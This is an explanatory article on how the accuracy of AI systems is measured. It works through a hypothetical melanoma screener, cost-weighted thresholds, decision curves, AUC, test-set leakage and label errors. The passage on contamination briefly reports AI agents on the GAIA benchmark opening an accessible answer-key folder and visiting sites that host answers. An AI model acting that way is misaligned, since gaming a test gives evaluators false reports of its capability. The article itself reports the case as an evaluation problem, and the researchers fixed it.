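# Accuracy of AI systems in deployment: how it is measured and how evaluation limits the harm of wrong outputs

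## What accuracy means for an AI system in use

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, loosely, how well its outputs match the right answers. Developers usually measure it before release by running the system on cases whose answers they already know and counting the matches. The result matters because people act on the outputs, as when a bank turns down a loan or a doctor sends a patient home. Evaluation means measuring a system's performance and judging whether it is good enough for a given use. It can give an estimate of how many wrong outputs to expect and whom they will affect, early enough for someone to change the system, restrict its use or keep it off the market, though it cannot correct a wrong output. How much protection this gives depends on what people measure as accuracy, and engineers, lawyers and standards bodies use the word in several ways.

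### The arithmetic of a screening system

A hypothetical system examines photographs of skin and raises an alarm when it detects signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Clinics use it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have melanoma. This share, called the prevalence, is far above the rate in the general population but makes the counting easy. The system finds 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly clears 95% of the people without melanoma (its specificity). These figures determine how many cases the system finds, how many it misses, how many people without melanoma it clears, and how many it wrongly flags.

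| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 found | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 missed | 9,405 cleared | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In technical terms, a false alarm is a false positive and a missed case is a false negative. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all outputs that are correct, here (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 94.95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases, here 90 / 585, or 15.4%. A person whom the screener flags therefore has about a one in six or seven chance of having melanoma, even though 94.95% of the screener's outputs are correct.

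A rule that never raises an alarm would be right about the 9,900 people without melanoma and wrong about the 100 who have it. Its accuracy would be 99%, four percentage points higher than the screener's, even though it would find no cancer.

The reason lies in how the average forms:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The screener's accuracy is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.009 + 0.9405 = 0.9495. Because only 1% of the people screened have melanoma, correct results for them can add at most one percentage point to the total. Compared with a rule that never flags anyone, the screener gains one correct answer for each true alarm and loses one for each false alarm, so it is more accurate only where true alarms outnumber false ones. With this sensitivity and specificity, that requires a prevalence above about 5.3%.

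Accuracy can mislead even when a test has perfect sensitivity. In *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, Davenport imagines a test that catches every case of a cancer affecting 1% of people but also flags 2% of those without it. Its error rate is 1.98%, compared with 1% for always answering "no cancer". The same problem arises when the thing to be detected is common. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

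*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with a skin cancer app whose makers claimed that it could detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always reported its absence could score about as well. The claim may be true, and the app may be good, but a buyer cannot judge the app's quality from that number alone.

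### A narrow sense and a broad one

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes accuracy as an AI system's ability to make correct judgements, for example by sorting information into the right categories, and to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions from data or models. The guidelines set seven requirements and place accuracy under technical robustness and safety. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the Commission had set up in 2018, presented them in April 2019.

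The group added three claims to that definition. The first is that well-formed development and evaluation can mitigate and correct the risks from inaccurate predictions. The second is that where occasional errors are unavoidable, the system should indicate how likely they are. The third is that a high level of accuracy matters most where the system directly affects human lives. For the screener, the second claim would mean attaching a probability to each alarm, which helps a doctor only if the stated probabilities match the actual rates of melanoma, a property called calibration. The group named no measure and no minimum score. If "correct judgements" meant only the share of correct outputs, the silent rule would satisfy the definition better than the screener, which the group is unlikely to have intended.

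The same ambiguity caused trouble when the EU drafted its AI Act. In early 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected that the draft relied wrongly on accuracy metrics. A cancer diagnosis system with high "accuracy", it argued, could still have a high rate of false negatives, with fatal results. The Commission addressed the objection when it asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write the technical standards for the law. The request now in force, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The Commission distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which it calls only one of several possible metrics.

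In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. In the broad sense, it is how well a system performs the task it was designed for, judged by whatever measures suit that task. The silent rule is 99% accurate in the narrow sense but fails completely at its task.

Judging accuracy in the broad sense requires stating the task, and the same four counts can lead to different judgments for different tasks. If the clinics use the screener to decide who should see a dermatologist, it sends 585 people instead of 10,000, and melanoma is about fifteen times as common among those 585 as among everyone screened. Roughly one in 940 of the people it clears has a melanoma that it missed. Many clinics might find that useful. If the clinics instead treat the system's output as a diagnosis, 495 of the 585 people who are told they have cancer do not have it.

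In the broad sense, accuracy is no longer a single number that two people could compute and agree on. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing and combining measures always involves judgements about which errors are acceptable, so "accurate enough" is never a purely technical finding. The narrow sense also involves a judgement, because counting every error equally treats all errors as equally harmful, but that judgement is harder to notice.

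Both senses also require a reference label, the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they grade an output. An accuracy figure can be no more reliable than its reference labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), adopts an international definition of accuracy as closeness to true values or to "values accepted as being true". In practice, many evaluations rely on accepted values. A patient's later outcome can settle whether a system identified a tumour correctly. But the ICO points out that there may be no objective truth about whether a social media post is offensive, and a system with a high score may only be reproducing the average opinion of the people who labelled the data.

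Accuracy has another meaning in data protection law, where it is a duty on organisations to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) treats it as one of four principles for AI, alongside fairness, data minimisation and security. Both meanings apply when a system produces data about a person. If the screener writes "probable melanoma" into a patient's file, the entry is personal data, and it is probably wrong. The ICO asks organisations to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, and to allow for the chance that they are mistaken before using them to make decisions, but it does not require a system to be right every time to comply.

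### Reliability, reproducibility and resistance to attack

People easily confuse accuracy with related properties such as reliability. In the definition NIST uses, reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The requirement can be a level of accuracy. For example, if a screener is required to find 90% of melanomas, and it does so in its first month but finds only 70% a year later, it was accurate enough at first but isn't reliable over the year.

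Reproducibility means that the same input under the same conditions gives the same result. It makes errors easier to investigate but not rarer, since a system can misread the same mole the same way every time. Resistance to attack concerns people who try to make the system fail. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the checklist that followed the High-Level Expert Group on AI's 2019 guidelines, includes the threat of model evasion, in which an attacker gets the system to classify data as the attacker wishes. For example, an applicant for life insurance might retouch a photograph so that the screener clears it. An accuracy figure based only on unaltered photographs does not measure how well the system resists such attacks.

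The silent rule is perfectly reproducible, and no doctored image can change its output, but it misses every melanoma.

*Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite pictures. It compared ordinary prediction accuracy with other qualities, such as how well a model detects inputs unlike those it was trained on. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, gains on the study's five metrics were mostly independent of one another. However, fine-tuning models that had already learned from other data and combining several models into one both raised all five. A better accuracy score is therefore weak evidence about the other qualities unless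 one knows how the developers obtained it. The study covered only image models, and the pattern may differ for other kinds of system.

### Inside robustness, beside it, or under a shared heading

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances vary. The three best-known frameworks each relate accuracy to robustness differently.

PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety* explains that the expert group divided the requirement of that name into four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. The group defined the whole requirement in terms of preventing harm, including when the environment in which a system operates changes. On this reading, the need to cope with change applies to accuracy as much as to security.

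The EU AI Act treats accuracy and robustness as separate but related requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their life. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Another recital summarises the expert group's requirement of technical robustness and safety without mentioning accuracy. The European Commission requested separate standards for accuracy and robustness but told the drafters to keep them coherent, and according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the drafters plan to cover both in a single document.

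NIST groups the two under "valid and reliable", which it presents as the base for every other characteristic of a trustworthy system. It cites a definition of validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The framework dates from 2023, and NIST is revising it.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, makes the three schemes easier to reconcile by separating robustness *of what*, the performance that should hold, from robustness *to what*, the disturbances it should withstand. Accuracy in the broad sense is a natural answer to the first question. On this view, a robustness claim has no content unless it includes a measure of accuracy, and an accuracy figure is incomplete without the range of conditions it applies to.

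### Accuracy across the contexts of use

If accuracy is a criterion of robustness, a system has to stay accurate across its deployment context, meaning the users, places, equipment, inputs and purposes with which people use it. A good average score on one test set, the cases with reference labels that developers keep out of training and use for measurement, does not establish that.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 melanomas in the invented example were photographed with clinic cameras and 20 with phones. The screener finds 78 of the 80 (97.5%) and 12 of the 20 (60%), so its overall sensitivity is still 90%. If a health service offers the screener to 10,000 people who all use phones, with the same prevalence and specificity, it will miss 40 melanomas instead of 10. Narrow accuracy will fall from 94.95% to 94.65%, a change that few people would notice on a dashboard.

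NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies its framework, advises evaluators to check whether measurements from one context carry over to others, and to look beyond averages for areas where the system fails and the harm may be serious. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

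Taken literally, the demand has no limit. NIST extends robustness to unanticipated uses, and acknowledges in its playbook that collecting data to reflect the full range of a system's operation is often difficult and sometimes impossible. The AI Act's reference to intended purpose makes the task more manageable, because it lets the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, specify the contexts it vouches for. A provider that discovers the gap between clinic cameras and phones can retrain the screener on more phone photographs, or sell it for clinic cameras only and state that limit in the instructions.

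## Choosing a measure that reflects the harm of each error

The silent rule, which never raises an alarm, scores higher on narrow accuracy than the melanoma screener because narrow accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Other measures weight the two errors differently. One way to choose the weights is to ask how many extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit of finding one more melanoma.

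### Balanced accuracy and the F-scores

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The screener scores (90% + 95%) / 2, or 92.5%. The silent rule scores 50%, and so does a rule that flags everyone. This ordering looks more sensible than the one narrow accuracy gives, but it depends on counting one miss as heavily as 99 false alarms. Finding one more of the 100 melanomas raises sensitivity by one percentage point, and 99 more false alarms among the 9,900 people without melanoma lower specificity by the same amount.

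Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that this holds generally: balanced accuracy gives an error more weight the rarer its true class is. If 10% of the people screened had melanoma, a miss would count as much as only nine false alarms, although it would be just as dangerous to the patient. A system can also score highly and still create a heavy workload. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early signs of cancer in the gullet, warns that when the disease is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

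F1 combines precision and recall (sensitivity) through their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 15.4% and a recall of 90%, the screener's F1 is 0.26. A system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everyone, because its precision would be very low. But the formula leaves out the 9,405 people whom the screener correctly clears, and the result depends on which group counts as the cases. If the clinics graded the same 10,000 outputs on how well the screener finds people *without* melanoma, its F1 would be 0.97.

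F1 also gives a miss less weight relative to a false alarm as the score rises. One miss counts as much as 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. Finding one more melanoma therefore offsets about 6.6 more false alarms for the screener, but only 1.5 for a system with an F1 of 0.8.

F-beta adds a setting, β, for people who care more about one kind of error:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × true positives / [(1 + β²) × true positives + β² × misses + false alarms]

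With β = 2, a miss carries four times the weight of a false alarm in the denominator of F-beta. Ferrer shows that F-beta still does not rank systems by their weighted error total alone. When two systems have the same total, it gives the higher score to the one that raises more alarms, whether or not the extra alarms are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that, because β acts non-linearly, developers who know how strongly to favour recall cannot easily translate that into a value of β, nor can auditors easily infer those priorities from the score.

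Tuning a system to maximise these measures builds their hidden weights into its behaviour. In simulations, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) lowered prevalence from one in a hundred to one in a million and looked for the decision threshold (the score above which a system raises an alarm) with the best F1. In one set of runs, this threshold rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99 as events became rarer. A developer who used it would have issued warnings of the rarest events only when the system was nearly certain.

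### Setting the threshold from the costs

Evaluators can instead state the weights openly. Suppose the screener gives each photograph a calibrated probability p of melanoma, so that, for example, 2% of the people with a score of 2% have the disease. Let c_FP be the harm of a false alarm and c_FN the harm of a miss, and let correct outputs have zero harm. The harm can be of any kind, including anxiety, a needless scar or a cancer that spreads.

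If the screener raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × c_FN. An alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does 50 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the clinics should send someone to a dermatologist even when that person is 98% likely to be healthy. The rule assumes that one decision doesn't affect another, so a clinic with a fixed number of appointments has to rank people instead.

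The same costs can grade alarms that a system has already given. The expected cost per person is:

c_FN × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + c_FP × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplied by 10,000 people, with a false alarm costing one unit, this gives the last two rows below.

| | Screener | Never alarm | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow accuracy | 94.95% | 99% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 50% | 50% |
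| F1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total cost, miss = 1 false alarm | 505 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Total cost, miss = 50 false alarms | 995 | 5,000 | 9,900 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, never alarming does the least harm, just as it scores best on narrow accuracy. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the screener does the least harm by a wide margin. It remains the best of the three whenever a miss is between 5.5 and about 940 times as harmful as a false alarm, so two doctors could disagree enormously about the harms and still both want to use it.

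Ferrer suggests dividing a system's cost by the cost of always alarming or never alarming, whichever is lower. At 50 to 1, the screener scores 995 / 5,000, or 0.20. A result above 1 means that the clinics would do better to ignore the system. Evaluators can also use the prevalence they expect in deployment, even if it differs from the prevalence in their test data. If only one person in 1,000 had melanoma, the screener would miss 1 of 10 cases and raise about 500 false alarms, for a cost of roughly 550. Never alarming would cost 500, so the screener would be worse than no screener, even though its sensitivity, its specificity and the weight given to each error had not changed.

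Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that how common a condition is in a population does not determine how harmful errors are in a decision about it, or vice versa. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, describe the belief that training data must be corrected for rare classes as a common misconception, since the aim is usually to minimise total cost.

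Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost should replace the composite scores entirely. Current practice is far from this. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At the two conferences that do not specialise in health, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported narrow accuracy, which weights all errors equally.

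### Comparing systems when the costs are uncertain

Few clinics could defend the figure 50 against 40 or 70. Decision curve analysis, which medical statisticians introduced in 2006, deals with this by comparing systems over a range of thresholds. For each threshold t it computes the net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, and t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. At a threshold of 1/51, this ratio is 1/50, so the screener's 495 false alarms offset 9.9 of its 90 true alarms. Its net benefit is 80.1 per 10,000 people, equivalent to finding about 80 melanomas with no false alarms. Never alarming scores 0 and always alarming scores −98. Net benefit ranks these options in the same order as total harm does, but in units that a doctor can picture.

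*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a system is better than never raising an alarm when its precision exceeds the threshold, and better than always raising one when the disease rate among the people it clears is below the threshold. The screener's precision is 15.4%, and about 0.11% of the people it clears have melanoma. It is therefore worth using at thresholds between about 0.11% and 15.4%, which correspond to the ratios of 940 and 5.5 found above.

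The plausible range of thresholds has to come from people who know the decision. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would perform at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, which means the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They consider a threshold of 2 or 3% a stretch for prostate biopsies, which are painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin biopsies.

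Van Calster and colleagues applied the method to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 894 women. Clinicians from several countries gave risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. At every threshold in that range, the model had a higher net benefit than giving all the women advanced surgery or giving them all conservative surgery, so the clinicians did not need to agree on a threshold. The study also shows that the simpler scores can mislead. ADNEX had been underestimating risk, and when the researchers corrected its probabilities, measures that reward accurate probabilities improved while most summary classification scores got markedly worse.

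A curve does not always identify a single best system, and Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over only the plausible range of cost ratios. They start from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not). This score equals the average cost over all possible cost ratios, including ones that no doctor would accept. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the cost assumptions built into such common scores "pathological", given that a missed disease is usually much worse than an unnecessary treatment.

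In their test case, Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take a preventive drug, and the recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which the researchers had trained around a 2% threshold, had the worst Brier score of the four over all cost ratios (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others; lower is better), but it performed best within the recommended range. This is to be expected given how it was trained, but a hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected it.

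### The case for measures without a threshold

A developer who does not yet know how clinics will use a system may prefer to judge its scores without choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when everyone with melanoma scores higher than everyone without it.

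AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Vickers and colleagues observe that dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change the AUC, but a man with a 40% risk of prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

Researchers disagree about whether AUC is also misleading when a disease is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual warning that among thousands of healthy people, even many false alarms amount to a low false-alarm rate, so the curve looks good. It recommends the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). They argue that it measures how well a model separates the sick from the healthy and was never meant to include the harm of errors, while the precision-recall alternative leaves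 out people whom the system correctly clears.

Another argument for AUC is its stability. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared 18 measures across 156 data scenarios and found that AUC ranked models most consistently as prevalence changed. That helps a developer choose between models, but it is a drawback for a clinic deciding whether to use one. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the screener goes from valuable to worse than no screening when prevalence falls from one person in 100 to one in 1,000, yet its AUC may not change.

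Flores and colleagues object to AUC on different grounds, following the statistician David Hand. When each decision stands alone, AUC averages performance over possible ratios between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, and the model's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. Two models can therefore be evaluated under different assumptions about the harm of a missed cancer. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that AUC provides no way to specify the harm of errors separately from a change in prevalence. Flores and colleagues accept AUC where places are limited and their number varies, as when a clinic refers the highest-scoring patients until its appointments run out.

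The argument for keeping the whole ROC curve is stronger than the argument for keeping the area under it. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* proves that some point on the outer edge of the candidates' ROC curves has the lowest expected cost, whatever the costs and the prevalence are. A developer can discard everything inside that edge and choose among the rest once the costs are known.

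The two camps agree more than their language suggests. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the review by Van Calster and colleagues, recommends AUC only together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. It also states that no AUC value is enough to call a model useful. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives similar advice for screening. It gives priority to sensitivity at a threshold fixed in advance, accompanied by specificity, precision at the expected prevalence, and cost.

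### Whether the harms fit on one scale

Someone still has to decide how heavily each kind of error counts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that every choice of measure involves a judgement, and here that judgement is a moral one. A developer who multiplies the penalty for a miss by some factor has judged how bad a late diagnosis is compared with needless examinations and worry. Reporting recall and precision separately only postpones the judgement until someone sets a minimum for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still see value in separate reporting because it lets outsiders see the priorities, and they want providers to document the moral reasoning along with the numbers.

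They also raise a difficulty for the whole cost-based approach. Using any such factor assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service can be measured on a common scale. Some philosophers deny this. On their view, the figure 50 does not estimate anything real, and a calculation built on it gives false precision to a choice that people should argue about openly.

The usual reply is that anyone who uses such a system applies an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. Vickers and colleagues note that a predicted risk of 40% cannot guide a decision if no one knows whether 40% is high or low. Suppose that a lower threshold would let the screener find five more melanomas but would also produce 500 more false alarms. A health service that lowers the threshold treats finding one more melanoma as worth 100 false alarms, and a service that refuses treats it as not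 worth that many. The choice affects patients even if the service never writes down a factor.

A rule such as "find at least 90% of melanomas" has the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold that achieves a fixed sensitivity can differ greatly between settings. The screener finds only 60% of cases on phone photographs, so it would have to flag many more people to reach 90%, and the rule sets no limit on how many.

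Any threshold implies a trade-off between the harms of different errors, even if nobody states it. But this doesn't show that a correct ratio between those harms exists. A threshold may reflect a shortage of dermatologists, a compromise in a committee or habit, and the ratio calculated from it afterwards may be one that nobody would defend. The right ratio may also differ from person to person. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about life with the side effects of treatment.

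A range of ratios is easier to defend than a single figure. For the screener, the range from 5.5 to 940 is wide enough that most disagreements about the ratio would not change the decision. Where the range is narrow, or the better of two systems changes within it, disagreement could change the decision, and the people affected have a claim to be heard.

The seriousness of an error can also vary from case to case. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of labelling toxic comments. If annotators split six to four, either label is defensible, but if all ten agree, a wrong label is a clear failure. The paper argues that even rough estimates of each error's seriousness are more informative than assuming all errors are equal, which is the default when evaluators make no estimates.

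### Numbers and boxes

When a system predicts a number, its errors differ in size as well as in kind. For example, two systems might each estimate the thickness of ten melanomas. One is wrong by 1 millimetre every time, while the other is exactly right nine times and wrong by 5 millimetres once. The second system has the lower mean absolute error (0.5 against 1), but the first has the lower mean squared error (1 against 2.5), because squaring makes an error five times as large count 25 times as much. Squared error suits tasks where one large mistake does more harm than many small ones. Both measures treat overestimates and underestimates alike, which would be wrong here if underestimating the thickness led to too little treatment.

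In object detection, evaluators must define a correct output before they can count any. Suppose the screener had to draw a box around each suspicious mole. Its box would almost never coincide with the one an expert drew. A draft European standard for computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the common solution, which is to divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover and accept a match if the result reaches a set value, typically 0.5. If both boxes are 10 millimetres square, a sideways shift of 3 millimetres gives 0.54, which counts as a match. A shift of 4 millimetres gives 0.43, so the mole counts as missed and the screener's box counts as a false alarm.

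In object detection, true negatives have no natural count, because an image contains endless places where a system could have drawn a box and did not. Specificity and narrow accuracy depend on that count, so they have no clear meaning here. F1 leaves out true negatives, which is a flaw when clinics screen patients but a reason to use it for object detection.

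## Measuring accuracy on a test set

The cost comparisons took the screener's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as known. In practice, evaluators estimate both from a limited number of photographs. They define the population, draw cases from it, obtain a reference label for each case, run the system, grade its outputs, and compute an estimate with a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the result. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases they drew. A mistake in an earlier step can shift the estimate, and a larger test set with the same mistake narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

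### Drawing the cases

For the screener, the population is everyone the clinics will screen. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 100 melanomas. Collecting that many photographs to get so few melanomas is expensive, so evaluators often assemble, say, 400 melanomas and 400 harmless moles instead. This doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, because each is measured on only one of the two groups, provided that the 400 melanomas are as hard to recognise as the ones clinics see. A set from a cancer hospital may contain mostly advanced tumours, which are usually easier to recognise.

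Precision changes with prevalence. On the 800 photographs, the screener would raise 360 true alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 94.7%, compared with 15.4% in the clinics. Evaluators who use such a set have to recompute precision for the prevalence they expect. Even a well-drawn sample gives little evidence about accuracy for cameras or patients missing from the population it was drawn from.

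### Cases that the system has already seen

A test case measures performance on new patients only if neither it nor a near copy was in the training data. Medical image collections often contain several pictures of the same patient, or even of the same mole. If developers split the pictures at random, some moles will have pictures in both the training data and the test set. The system can then score well by recognising the mole instead of the disease.

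*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found this kind of leakage in DermaMNIST, a popular collection of skin images, and offered a corrected version. Leakage was far worse in a brain-scan collection, even though its description said that training and test images did not overlap. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that a first search for duplicates linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to training images. A second search, which included mirrored and rotated copies, raised the figure to 1,269, or 79%. Only 329 original test images were free of overlap, and all of them showed a tumour, so they could not be used to measure specificity.

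The usual remedy is to split the data by patient instead of by image. *EnsembleSkinNet*, which describes a skin cancer classifier, put all images of a patient or lesion into the same part of the data and kept one image from each group of near duplicates. This works only if the records show which images come from the same patient or lesion. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* provides an anonymous patient number for every image. The dataset's curators later added lesion identifiers and a list of 425 identical images included through a clerical error.

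Language models can also encounter test questions during training, because developers train them on large amounts of public text. This text may include benchmarks, the shared test sets on which many developers report scores. This is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company probed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorised material. All of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and produced the new code down to the line numbers. The probes show that the models had seen certain tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores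 on the benchmark.

An agent, a language model that takes actions with software tools, can also find the answers during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports this problem in GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks. The answer key was in a folder that the agents could open, and many went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers removed the key and blocked the sites.

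Repeated tuning on one test set can inflate a score even when no test case enters the training data. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the screener, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and test them all on the same 100 melanomas. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will find about 95 on average, by luck. If they make mostly the same errors, the inflation is smaller. Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing between versions on a separate validation set and using the test set once, at the end.

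Keeping the test data secret is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models in a closed environment. Under NIST's road map (2026), data providers submit a task and a dataset that others cannot access, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, which use images of quantum dots (641 trials), genome variants (10,000 trials) and public safety events (3,000 trials). The public safety test uses a detection cost function, which weights misses and false alarms separately, as expected cost does.

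AITE started with results from a single example model. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Keeping a test set secret doesn't correct wrong reference labels, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. It also doesn't stop developers from submitting many versions and keeping the best, unless the rules limit the number of submissions.

### Obtaining reference labels

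The reference label for a suspicious mole usually comes from a biopsy, and doctors have little reason to biopsy someone the screener has cleared. If the clinics biopsied only the 585 people with alarms, they would find 90 melanomas and never learn of the 10 that the screener missed, so the screener's measured sensitivity would be 100%. To avoid this error, evaluators have to examine at least a random sample of the people without alarms, or follow them long enough for missed cancers to appear.

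Labels can also be wrong, and when a disease is rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose the labellers mistake 1% of the harmless cases for melanoma. The reference labels then contain 199 melanomas, 99 of them false. The screener flags 90 of the real ones and about 5 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity is 95 / 199, or 48%, although it still finds 90% of real melanomas. This assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated to the screener's. If the screener learned from the same labellers and copies their mistakes, those mistakes count as correct answers.

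*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* found errors of this kind in a public archive of 1,224 microscope images. In 14 cases, the same image file appeared in both the "normal" and the "cancer" folder. A system that always gives the same output for the same image must get one copy in each pair wrong, so no such system can score above 98.9% on the full archive. The search found these errors only because the labels contradicted each other, so it would have missed a mislabelled image that had no duplicate.

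Wrong answer keys distort some measures more than others. τ-bench tests agents on customer service tasks such as changing flight bookings, and an earlier audit found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was clearly higher on those 26, and the agents' confidence matched their results much better. An agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

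### Running the system and grading its answers

Evaluators should test the same version, with the same settings, that people will use. For the screener, that includes the decision threshold. For a language model, it includes how much the model reasons before it answers, which can greatly affect accuracy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related questions. They estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each. The estimate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 80.5% of groups at its high reasoning setting and 63.1% at its low one.

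Grading the screener only requires comparing each alarm with a label. Free-text answers are harder to grade because a correct answer can take many forms. Evaluators increasingly use another language model as the grader. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, values this practice for its scale and consistency, but a consistent grader can still make the same mistakes repeatedly.

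*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the grader like a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The raw score is then:

share marked correct = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

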